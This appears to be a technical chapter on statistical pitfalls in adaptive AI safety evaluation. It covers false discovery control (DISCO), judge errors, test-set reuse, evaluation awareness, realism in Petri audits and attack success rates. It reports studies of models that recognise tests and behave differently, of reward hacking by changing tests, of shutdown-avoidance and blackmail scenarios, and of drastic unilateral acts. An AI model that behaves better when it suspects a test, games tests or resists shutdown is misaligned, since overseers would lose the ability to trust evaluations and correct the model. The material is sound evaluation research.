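Gelman and Loken use two studies to show how much freedom researchers have without noticing it. Both appeared in the same psychology journal in the same year and looked for effects of the menstrual cycle, one on the colour of women's clothes and the other on their politics. The clothing study compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days and reported an effect on women in general. The politics study compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and reported opposite effects on single and married women. Gelman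 and Loken accept that neither team was fishing for results. Each choice would have seemed to follow from the theory, because a researcher sees only one set of data.

They accept refining a hypothesis after looking at the data, and do it themselves, but they object that the resulting significance level no longer means what it appears to mean. They add that the problem would be minor if real differences and samples were large and measurements precise. An evaluator who notices that three failures involve dates has reason to worry about this problem, but much less after seeing 8 failures in 20 follow-up tests of one category, when 2% is normal.

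The usual remedy is to register the analysis before collecting the data. An adaptive evaluator can't do this at the outset, because they are still searching for what to test. But once they have finished exploring, they can write down the hypothesis, the kind of input it covers, what will count as a failure and how many tests they will run, before collecting new responses to test it. The new inputs have to come from the description of the suspected failure mode, because small variations on the original failures would show only that those particular inputs are hard.

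### The share of findings that are false

A new test can check a single hypothesis fairly, but an evaluator who tests many hypotheses this way will still report some false ones. Suppose a search proposes 100 failure modes, of which 5 are real. The evaluator runs a new test of each, with an 80% chance of confirming a real one and a 5% chance of confirming a false one. About four real failure modes and five false ones will pass, so more than half of the reported failure modes will be false, even though the evaluator tested each one correctly.

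The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported findings that are false:

FDR = average of (false findings / all findings)

The false discovery rate is the average share of reported patterns that are false, counting a run with no findings as zero. An evaluator who keeps this rate at 10% can tell a developer that about nine in ten of the reported patterns should be real, on average over many such reports.

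Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this rate for five existing ways of searching. The simplest was to ask the target to describe its own behaviour. The most adaptive was an investigator model that kept a log of every query and response and used it to plan the next queries. The searches had five tasks. In the text tasks, they looked for dishes whose recipes the target writes at greater length in French than in English, and for topics on which it doesn't hedge. In the image tasks, they looked for prompts that make the target draw right-handed people or cats of a particular colour, and for symmetrical pictures that it completes well or badly. Most of these patterns are quirks rather than failures, but the same statistics apply to both. The researchers checked each reported pattern on 100 new queries.

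Averaged over all the tasks, the methods' false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. On single tasks they ranged from 0.08 to 1. Asking the target about itself did worst on the text tasks, at 0.93. The investigator did best on them, at 0.27, but its rate on the image tasks was 0.53. The ranking of the methods also depended on which model did the searching. On the recipe task with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the evaluator, the investigator had a rate of 0.19, while a method that writes batches of awkward queries had a rate of 0.83. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator, the investigator's rate was 0.45 and the batch method's was 0.08. A developer therefore can't assume that a search method that worked well with one model will be reliable with another.

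### Confirming on new queries

Madras and colleagues then added a confirmation stage to each method. The search spends half the budget finding hypotheses, and the other half goes on new queries to test them. Each test yields an e-value, the measure of evidence from the sceptic's bet, which averages at most 1 for a false hypothesis. A procedure called *eBH* then decides which hypotheses to report. If there are *K* hypotheses and the target rate is 10%, the evaluator reports the top *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which all *k* have evidence of at least

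10*K* / *k*

Suppose there are 20 hypotheses. The best four have evidence of 120, 90, 70 and 30, and the rest are below 10. Reporting one hypothesis would require evidence of 200, reporting two would require 100 for each, reporting three would require 67 for each, and reporting four would require 50 for each. The top three all exceed 67, but the fourth is below 50, so the evaluator reports three. None of them has the 200 needed to be reported alone.

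The rule works because each false hypothesis in a report of *k* findings adds 1/*k* to the false share, and it is reported only if its evidence is at least 10*K*/*k*. It therefore adds at most its evidence divided by 10*K*. The evidence for a false hypothesis averages at most 1, so each one adds at most 1/(10*K*) on average. There are at most *K* false hypotheses, so the false share averages at most 10%. This holds even when the hypotheses overlap, as they usually do when one model proposes them all.

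With this stage added, the false discovery rates fell to around the 10% target. They were 2% or less on the text tasks and averaged between 7% and 19% on the image tasks. The method of asking the target about itself still reached 29% on the handedness task. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were worded too loosely to mean the same thing when retested.

The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average for the same budget. The better searches lost a smaller share of theirs. On the text tasks, the investigator's true discoveries fell from 4.0 to 3.0 per run, while those of a search that spread its queries evenly over fixed categories fell from 1.3 to 0.3.

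### DISCO

The eBH rule needs *K* in advance, but an evaluator exploring an unfamiliar model seldom knows how many hypotheses there will be time to test. The safe choice is the largest number that the budget allows. With 900 queries in batches of 30, that is 30. If the evaluator ends up spending three batches on each hypothesis, it tests only ten, and the required evidence is three times as high as it would have been with the right number. DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. It works in rounds:

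1. A language model, the selector, proposes a new hypothesis or returns to one that is still open.
2. If the hypothesis is new, another model instance chooses the statistical test, the baseline and the direction of the effect. These stay the same in later rounds.
3. A separate call to a model writes a batch of queries. It receives the task, the hypothesis and a list of queries to avoid repeating, but no earlier responses.
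4. The target answers, a judge labels the answers, and the program calculates a p-value for the batch. It multiplies the hypothesis's evidence so far by κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the evaluator fixes beforehand. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5.
5. The program closes the hypothesis if its evidence reaches 50 or drops below 0.99, or after three batches.

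When the budget runs out, the program applies eBH to all the hypotheses, with a small adjustment to the target rate.

The selector sees only the wording of each earlier hypothesis, how many batches it has had, and whether the evidence is weak, moderate or strong. It never sees the target's responses or the exact evidence, because an evaluator who can see the evidence can influence *K* by choosing when to stop. Suppose every hypothesis is false, and the evaluator stops as soon as one has enough evidence to report. The first needs evidence of 10, which a false hypothesis has at most a 1/10 chance of reaching. If it fails, the evaluator tests a second, which needs 20 and has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching it, and so on. Over five hypotheses, the chance of a false report can reach 21%. If the evaluator had fixed *K* at five in advance, each hypothesis would have needed evidence of 50, and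 the chance of a false report would have been at most 10%.

The selector receives only a coarse label, so it can't respond to differences in evidence within the same label. It can still respond when a false hypothesis reaches 50 by chance. Madras and colleagues calculate the probability of this by simulation, and it averaged about 4% on the text tasks and 2% on the image tasks. The 10% limit is therefore guaranteed only for runs in which no false hypothesis reaches 50.

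The proof assumes that the evaluator sets the rules for closing and labelling hypotheses beforehand, and that the selector sees nothing else about the results. It also assumes a known distribution of p-values for false hypotheses, which randomization can provide. The target's answer must depend only on the current input, which is true of an unchanging model that gets each query in a new conversation, but not of one that remembers earlier tests. DISCO also doesn't let the selector keep the evidence for a hypothesis after rewording it, although investigators often want to narrow an idea as they learn more. Madras and colleagues leave that problem open.

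| Method | True discoveries per run, text | True discoveries per run, images | False discovery rate, text | False discovery rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 4.0 | 3.5 | 27% | 53% |
| Investigator with confirmation stage | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2% | 10% |
| Rounds like DISCO's, with *K* set to the maximum | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1% | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0% | 1% |
| Rounds like DISCO's, reporting anything with evidence above 10 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1% | 1% |

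DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than the version with *K* set to the maximum. This is the most informative comparison, because the two work in much the same way. DISCO's advantage over the investigator is harder to interpret, because the older methods could report only a limited number of patterns. On the symmetry task, DISCO found only about one real pattern per run, while the investigator without confirmation found more than two.

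The method in the last row makes no allowance for the number of hypotheses, yet it did about as well as DISCO. The language models probably proposed many true hypotheses on these tasks, so fewer could be false. In a simulation where true patterns were rare, the same method exceeded the target rate while DISCO stayed below it. An evaluator looking for rare failures faces conditions similar to those in the simulation and has more need of the guarantee.

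Hiding the responses did not noticeably hurt the search. Madras and colleagues also ran a version of DISCO with a weaker guarantee, whose selector could see the exact evidence and summaries of the target's responses. On the text tasks, it made 5.3 true discoveries per run, compared with 8.9 for the version with coarse labels. The two versions used different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the responses.

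All these figures rely on the same evaluator and target for the final check. If the evaluator's queries have an odd style that brings out a pattern, the 100 new queries will share that style, and the pattern may not appear for ordinary users.

### When the judge is wrong

Fresh queries also can't expose an error that the judge makes every time. If a judge mistakes crime fiction for advice on committing crimes, it will count each new story as another example of the supposed failure mode.

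When real failures are rare, even a judge that makes few mistakes can produce mostly false reports. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 probes to a target that fails on 0.1% of them, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of sound responses. The judge will flag about 20 sound responses and, at best, the one real failure. About 20 of the 21 reported failures are then false, although the judge classifies about 98% of all responses correctly.

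A search that makes enough attempts will produce a false alarm, even if it learns nothing from earlier results. An adaptive search makes this problem worse because it steers towards the judge's mistakes as well as real failures, and a harmless response that the judge wrongly marks as a failure may be easier to find than a real one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human graders. The researchers used five methods, from plain requests to automated searches, to seek harmful responses from four open models. People then graded 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of truly harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. They may be more accurate on ordinary responses, but the sample contained only responses that one judge had already flagged,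 and those are the ones a search reports.

One of the methods tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, it ranked first on success rate according to the judge, but last after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful.

The evidence is less clear for searches that use the judge's score to plan each step. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured how well a judge called JailJudge ranked harmful responses above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.64 on responses from an ordinary search and 0.48 on responses from a version that used a judge's feedback. The drop is consistent with the search drifting towards the judge's mistakes, but it is a single comparison. In general, humans did not rate the responses as more harmful as the searches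 went on, and the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so those searches may not have been making much progress.

The remedy is to have a second judge recheck the flagged responses. In the example with 1,000 probes, a second judge with the same 2% error rate, whose mistakes are independent of the first judge's, would leave an average of 0.4 false reports alongside the one real failure. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, about ten false reports remain, and fewer than one in ten of the remaining reports is real.

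Automated judges seem to make the same mistakes as each other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which almost all the judges agreed with each other but disagreed with people. One judge assessed 54% of responses correctly overall, but only 17% of those that all the other judges got wrong. A vote among several models is therefore a poor substitute for a person. However, people can check a random sample of the flagged responses instead of all of them. If they check 50 and confirm 10 as failures, the precision is about 20%, and the evaluator can scale down the number of failures accordingly. The sample has to come from the same search, since precision varies with the search method.

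The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses for each kind of request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 20%, a single flagged response has a 20% chance of being real, while a set of five has a 67% chance of including at least one real one, provided the judge's mistakes are independent.

### Retesting after a repair

After the evaluator reports real failures, the developer tries to repair them and often reruns the same tests. A pass shows that those inputs no longer cause failures, but it is weak evidence that the rest of the failure mode is fixed, because the developer may have trained the model on those inputs or adjusted its instructions until they passed. New inputs from the same category are a better test. By the rule of three, if the model passes 60 of them without a failure, its failure rate in the category is probably below 5%.

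Reusing tests can also mislead a developer who never trains on them. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, and the developer tries 20 repairs that have no effect. If the repaired versions fail independently of one another on the same 200 tests, the best one will appear to fail only about 6% of the time. The developer will probably keep that version and report an improvement.

The error grows when later versions build on the results of earlier ones. Someone who knows none of the answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions could submit 100 sheets of random answers and see the score for each. They could then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, and answer each question by majority vote of the sheets. The result would score about 60% on the test and 50% on new questions.

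Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to reuse a set of tests safely by limiting what the developer learns from it. The developer works freely with one set of data and can consult a second set, the *holdout*, only through a program called Thresholdout. If a result on the working data is close to the result on the holdout, the program only confirms that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The noise keeps any answer from depending much on a single test. The number of questions the program can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of results that don't hold up is at most proportional to the square of that size.

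Part of their reasoning applies to any evaluator who gives short answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 sequences. Suppose that for each fixed sequence, the developer's next conclusion would have a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Then the chance that it is wrong for the sequence that actually occurs is at most about one in 1,000, however the developer used the answers. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar but stricter arrangement, in which scientists explore one set of data and receive only a yes or no for each finding from a second set.

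Competitions have the same difficulty because teams submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that shows a team a new score only if its submission clearly beats the team's previous best, and otherwise keeps the old score. The guesser with 100 random sheets would learn nothing from most of them. Blum and Hardt prove that this leaderboard stays accurate, and it also worked well on real submissions from the competition site Kaggle. The protection weakens if one team opens many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many items.

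These precautions may seem excessive given the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the best-known image benchmarks. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for both benchmarks, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but apparently because they were slightly harder. If the models had become fitted to the old images, later models should have lost the most accuracy, since researchers had had longer to tune them against those images. Instead, each point of improvement on the old tests went with more than a point of improvement on the new ones.

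*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that a new test set for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, also revealed no such overfitting. The paper attributes this to the models' similarity to one another. If they mostly get the same images wrong, hundreds of models amount to far fewer separate attempts. The paper also cites Blum and Hardt's argument that reusing a test set does less harm when researchers pay attention only to models that beat the previous best, which is how the Ladder works. The size of the benchmarks must have helped too. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 90%, the best of 20 equally good models will look only about half a percentage point better than it is, compared with four points in the example with 200 tests.

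Reusing tests is riskier for an evaluator who finds failures in a language model than it was for image researchers. The evaluator may have only 40 or 200 tests, and the developer intends to change the model's behaviour on the inputs that failed. Image researchers compared scores but weren't supposed to train on the test images. A developer can hardly repair a failure without seeing an example, and once the evaluator has handed over an input, neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder can make it a fair test again. The evaluator can hand over some of the failures from each category and keep the rest unseen for the retest.

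## When the tested system reacts to the testing

Keeping some failures back for a retest, like most of the methods described so far, relies on the target giving the same distribution of responses to an input whatever tests came before it. In symbols,

P(*y*ₜ given *x*ₜ and all earlier tests and responses) = P(*y*ₜ given *x*ₜ)

A language model may answer the same question differently each time because it usually picks its words partly at random. Some statistical methods for testing it still require the probabilities of its answers to stay the same. The rule of three multiplies the chances of separate passes, importance weighting adds up results as if they all described one failure rate, and DISCO's p-values assume that each response depends only on the current input.

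The sceptic's bet is less demanding. A target can change during the audit without causing extra false alarms, as long as its chance of success never falls below the claimed 90%. But the result then describes only the target's behaviour during the audit, which may differ from its behaviour with users.

The assumption fails if the target recognizes the test (which researchers call *evaluation awareness*) and behaves differently, if it remembers earlier tests, or if its developer updates it between tests. A target that recognizes every question in a public benchmark still satisfies the equation, though its results may reveal little about ordinary use. In an adaptive audit, clues that the target is being tested can build up from one message to the next, so its response to a message depends on what the evaluator did earlier.

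### What gives an audit away

Models can recognise fixed tests too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned in its reasoning that it was facing a test question on 34.5% of items from MMLU and 43% of items from TruthfulQA. But the author of a fixed test can check it in advance for clues that it is a test, whereas an adaptive auditor has to invent a user, files and tool results as it goes and keep them all consistent.

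In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave a language model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the audit. When it picked correctly, they counted how often its reasoning cited four giveaways: an environment that was too clean, unrealistic behaviour by the user, artificial pressure, and inconsistent tool results. Adaptive testing can make the last two worse, because an auditor may push harder after a refusal, and a longer search gives it more chances to contradict itself.

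Suppose a target fails 20% of the time when it believes a situation is real and 2% of the time when it suspects a test, and each message from the auditor has a 5% chance of making it suspicious. After 10 messages, the target is suspicious in 40% of audits and its failure rate is 12.8%. After 30 messages, it is suspicious in 79% of audits and the rate is 5.9%. The search itself has lowered the failure rate, but a reader could easily mistake the drop for evidence that the target resists prolonged pressure well.

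Recognising a test doesn't always change a system's behaviour, though, and when it does, the change isn't always for the better. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which altering models' internal representations of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models. In another study they cite, adding or removing remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on the answers. Unrealistic audits may also overstate a problem. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, mention audits of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero.

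### Making audits more realistic

In Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic added a realism classifier, a language model instructed to spot implausible behaviour by the auditor. It checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends it back for rewriting if it looks too unrealistic. The classifier is meant to remove clues that the target is being tested when they come from poor simulation, such as an implausible user or an obviously planted temptation. It has to leave clues that belong to the scenario, because a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority must give the model that authority. Anthropic also revised the scenarios by hand, adding names and background so that the auditor had less to invent.

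Anthropic tried both changes on ten models. Among the Claude models, mentions of being in a test fell by a median of 21.7% with the revised scenarios, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so with both changes a model that had mentioned testing in 20% of audits would still do so in about 10%. Most targets misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. This probably doesn't mean they were safer, because the more realistic audits introduced temptations later and surrounded them with routine material. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the temptations, so the added realism made the audits somewhat less effective at finding misbehaviour.

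Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real codebases, tool definitions and *system prompts* (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). In their five scenarios, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, but no correct code can pass one of those tests. An agent that changes the tests anyway is *reward hacking*. To measure realism, they used pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which a judge takes the audit for the real transcript, and it would be 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart. Over 50 audits in each condition, the real materials raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

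The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not hack significantly more or less often. The experiment can't establish that recognition made no difference to this behaviour. The judge still picked out the audit in two-thirds of the pairs, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain which situation they are in. The sample was also small, with 50 audits in each condition, so a hack rate between 20% and 80% would have to change by roughly 16 to 20 percentage points to be significant.

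Real materials helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In one such scenario, the target learns that a newer model is about to replace it and has a chance to prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario alone raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

Ahlqvist and colleagues use more computation for each of the auditor's actions. In their method, *critique refinement*, the auditor drafts an action and a copy of the target explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and a copy of the target chooses between the old and new versions. In the main experiment, which covered 149 scenarios, four drafts each went through two rounds of this, and the copy then chose the most realistic of the four.

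| Target | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate with critique refinement | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The last column doesn't isolate the effect of evaluation awareness, because the audits had also changed. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's score came from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human it could reach. The realistic audits never produced that combination. In the realistic audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, whereas ordinary audits of the same scenarios made the harm explicit, and the model refused. The realistic audits also followed their instructions less closely, especially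 with GPT-5.5.

The same money could be spent on a longer search. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches. The worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than critique refinement produced, but it was less realistic. Even the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues think the longer search is better for eliciting misbehaviour from current models, which seldom appear to game tests, and critique refinement is better if gaming is the main worry.

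They also ran targets inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, while the auditor supplied the user's messages and the tool results. This raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The other three targets' gains were too small to be significant, and none of the five targets mentioned testing noticeably less often.

### What the realism measures miss

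Verbalized awareness is the share of transcripts in which the target mentions, in its reasoning or its answer, that it may be in a test. It sets a lower limit on awareness, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it mentioned testing unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so tracking only the mentions would have made the newer model seem less aware.

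The realism win rate measures whether a model can tell an audit from real use when someone shows it both and asks which is which. During a task, the target isn't asked this and has no second example to compare, so Ahlqvist and colleagues regard the measure as probably closer to an upper limit on the target's awareness of being tested.

The win rate also depends on how the evaluator sets up the comparison. Achu Menon, a researcher in an AI safety mentoring programme, found that judges rated the same audit as more realistic when it came second in the pair. The difference was 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 7 to 9 with Claude Opus 4.5. Showing each audit equally often in both positions removes this bias, but the result still depends on whether judges score transcripts one at a time or in pairs. When they scored them one at a time, every audit scored below every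 real transcript, which implies a win rate of zero. In pairs, with the order balanced, the same audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

A low win rate may also reflect an unusual scenario rather than a poor simulation. Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge real conversations to be tests when they contained harmful requests. It also mentioned testing in about 1% of its replies to such requests. An audit that aroused no suspicion could therefore be less like real use than one that aroused a little. To predict how a target will behave with users, an audit should make it as suspicious as the same situation would in real use.

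### Keeping only transcripts that never mention testing

If an evaluator rewrites every scenario in which the target mentions testing until the mentions stop, the final scenarios may be realistic, or the target may still recognize them as tests without saying so. Kissane and colleagues tried something similar on about 111 scenarios, telling the auditor to roll back and rewrite its message whenever the target mentioned testing. The target mentioned testing less often in the final branches, but the team abandoned the approach.

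Discarding transcripts that mention testing would cut the share of recognized tests from 12.5% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 45.5% to 44.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The remaining transcripts would look equally clean for both models. These figures assume that a model's answers afterwards reveal exactly which tests it recognized at the time, and that it mentioned testing only in those. The assumption is rough, because the question itself can make a model suspicious, but the filter can't be trusted without knowing how often the target recognizes a test without mentioning it.

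*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, demonstrates the problem with models trained to add type hints, an optional kind of label in Python code, more often when a prompt looks like a test. The researchers resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment, and a smaller model 65.3 points more often. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the result shows that a model can recognise a test without detectably mentioning it in its reasoning, but doesn't show that this usually happens.

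Telling the two explanations apart takes evidence from outside the filtered transcripts. If the target behaves better when it recognizes a test, the explanations make different predictions:

| Check on the remaining scenarios | If they are realistic | If the target recognizes them silently |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the target that it is in a test | Failures become rarer | Little change |
| Weaken the target's internal signal for "test" | Little change | Failures become more common |
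| Compare with closely matched real requests | Similar failure rates | More failures on the real requests |

If neither of the first two checks changes anything, the evaluator can worry less about recognition, because it probably doesn't affect the behaviour being tested.

The second check, *steering*, adds a pattern of numbers to the model's *activations*, its internal state as it processes text. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* reports that steering a model towards "test" or "deployment" shifted its use of type hints in the expected direction, even when the model answered without reasoning first. Steering may also disturb other parts of the model's processing, so the evaluator should compare its effect with that of a random pattern of the same size.

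Evaluators can also try to detect from a model's activations whether it recognises a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. It didn't mention any suspicion that it was being tested, but the description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

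Researchers can't directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use, shifted in the direction they steered the model, and fell when they made the tests more realistic. This held even for transcripts with almost no verbalized awareness. The method flagged two of 50 real Claude Code transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. But the descriptions often contain false details about the text, and the method flags a transcript if any one of 50 sampled descriptions mentions a test. If one description in 1,000 did so by mistake, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

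Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognizes a test, without mentioning the test or the sign in its reasoning. The sign provides the missing labels for checking methods that detect this recognition. They tried three families of methods, including ten simple classifiers called *linear probes*, but none could reliably predict the sign from the model's activations. They did not try the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

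Montoya and colleagues had more success with probes, which scored 0.81 and 0.71 on their two models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they used models that had learned to react to test-like coding prompts, while Donnelly and colleagues had to predict whether the model recognized each prompt across many subjects. Their section sign, under the instructions meant to encourage it, appeared on 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It therefore tracks recognition of exam questions better than the kind of suspicion that matters most in a safety audit.

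The comparison with real requests seems the most dependable check, because it doesn't require anyone to work out what the model believes. But it is also the hardest to arrange for the scenarios that matter most, since few real users give a model evidence of fraud and a way to contact the authorities.

### Memory of earlier tests

Petri's auditor can roll back a conversation so that an earlier refusal doesn't make the target more cautious. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode and is instructed to roll back liberally whenever the target declines or is lukewarm about the user's plans. The resulting failure rate applies to users who start afresh after each refusal. Users who keep arguing in the same conversation may get a different response, so an evaluator interested in them shouldn't roll back.

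Starting a new conversation doesn't fully reset a target that keeps notes between conversations. Suppose a target fails 10% of the time when its memory is empty, but saves a note after its first refusal and then fails only 2% of the time. If an evaluator runs 50 tests from one account, the target has a 33% chance of passing them all. With a new account for each test, the chance would be 0.5%. After 50 passes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% on the failure rate, but the rate for a new user is 10%.

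Carry-over is harder to detect in an adaptive evaluation because the order of the tests isn't random. If the evaluator turns to medical questions late in the search and finds few failures, the target may be good at medicine or may have become more cautious. Repeating a few early tests at random points later can help distinguish these explanations. A better solution is to restore the target's memory to the same saved state before every test. That state can be empty, or it can resemble the memory of a typical user if the evaluator wants to know how the target treats people it already has notes on.

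### Results that expire

A developer may also change the system during an evaluation. If the developer blocks each failure as soon as the evaluator reports it, later tests run on a different system, and the overall failure rate doesn't describe any single version. The evaluator needs access to a fixed version, or at least a record of which version gave each response.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems that would have no fixed versions. Developers now usually freeze a model before they test and release it, so a test result remains valid until the next update. A model that learned continually would change its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, while people were using it. The article gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Users who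 object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, although nobody has attacked it. After six months, the results of the original refusal test no longer describe how the assistant behaves.

Undoing this kind of learning is harder than deleting a document from a system's memory, because developers have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The article offers arguments rather than experiments, and its author thinks the leading models are still some way from continual learning at scale.

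One of its proposals is to limit how far a system may drift from the tested version, and to retest it if it drifts further. In principle, evaluators could then work out how many updates a test result remains valid for. Suppose 300 random tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1%, and the developer can guarantee that no update raises the rate in use by more than 0.5 percentage points. The limit reaches 3% after four updates, so a regulator who accepts at most 3% would require new tests before the fifth.

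Such a guarantee is hard to make. A developer can measure exactly how much the weights have changed, but a small change can have a large effect on some inputs, and finding those inputs takes more testing. By the article's own account, none of its proposals is fully developed. Frequent testing would also give the system more tests to learn from, and it might learn to pass them without becoming safer. The evaluator can prevent this by testing a copy with learning switched off, but the result then applies to that copy, and the version in use continues to change.

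## Planning an adaptive evaluation and comparing systems

Developers often want to know whether one model is safer than another, or whether a new version is safer than the last. Running a separate adaptive search on each model can't show this, because the models face different tests. A difference in the number of failures may come from the models or from the searches.

In the earlier example with 20 kinds of task, the search alone can produce very different results for two identical targets. Suppose both have the weak category, and the evaluator uses the adaptive plan on each. The first round finds the weakness 40% of the time, so there is a 48% chance of finding it in only one target. The evaluator will then typically find about nine failures in that target and zero or one in the other.

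### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually base comparisons in adversarial testing on the *attack success rate*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these comparisons are often poor evidence for the conclusions drawn from them. A comparison is sound, they say, if the rates estimate comparable quantities and if they measure those quantities accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

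Despite its name, an attack success rate is usually the share of *goals* that the attacker achieves, not the share of attempts that work. It therefore depends on how many attempts each goal gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
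|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |

If each attempt to attack a target has a 1% chance of succeeding, the attack success rate will be 1% in a study that allows one attempt and 63% in a study that allows 100.

Published studies have compared success rates over many attempts with success rates from a single attempt. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on the model Llama 2 13B succeeded for 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an established method. But their attack could choose the best of 392 responses to each request, while the established method got a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two figures don't show which attack is more effective.

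They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B without any attack method, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries. Chu and colleagues had earlier reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, with about 50 tries each, and 31% for plain requests with one try. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the best method's apparent advantage over plain requests may have come from the extra tries.

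The number of attempts per request can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose target A complies with each of 100 harmful requests 1% of the time, while target B always complies with two of them and never with the other 98. With one attempt per request, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once is 1% for A and 2% for B. With 100 attempts per request, it is 63% for A and still 2% for B.

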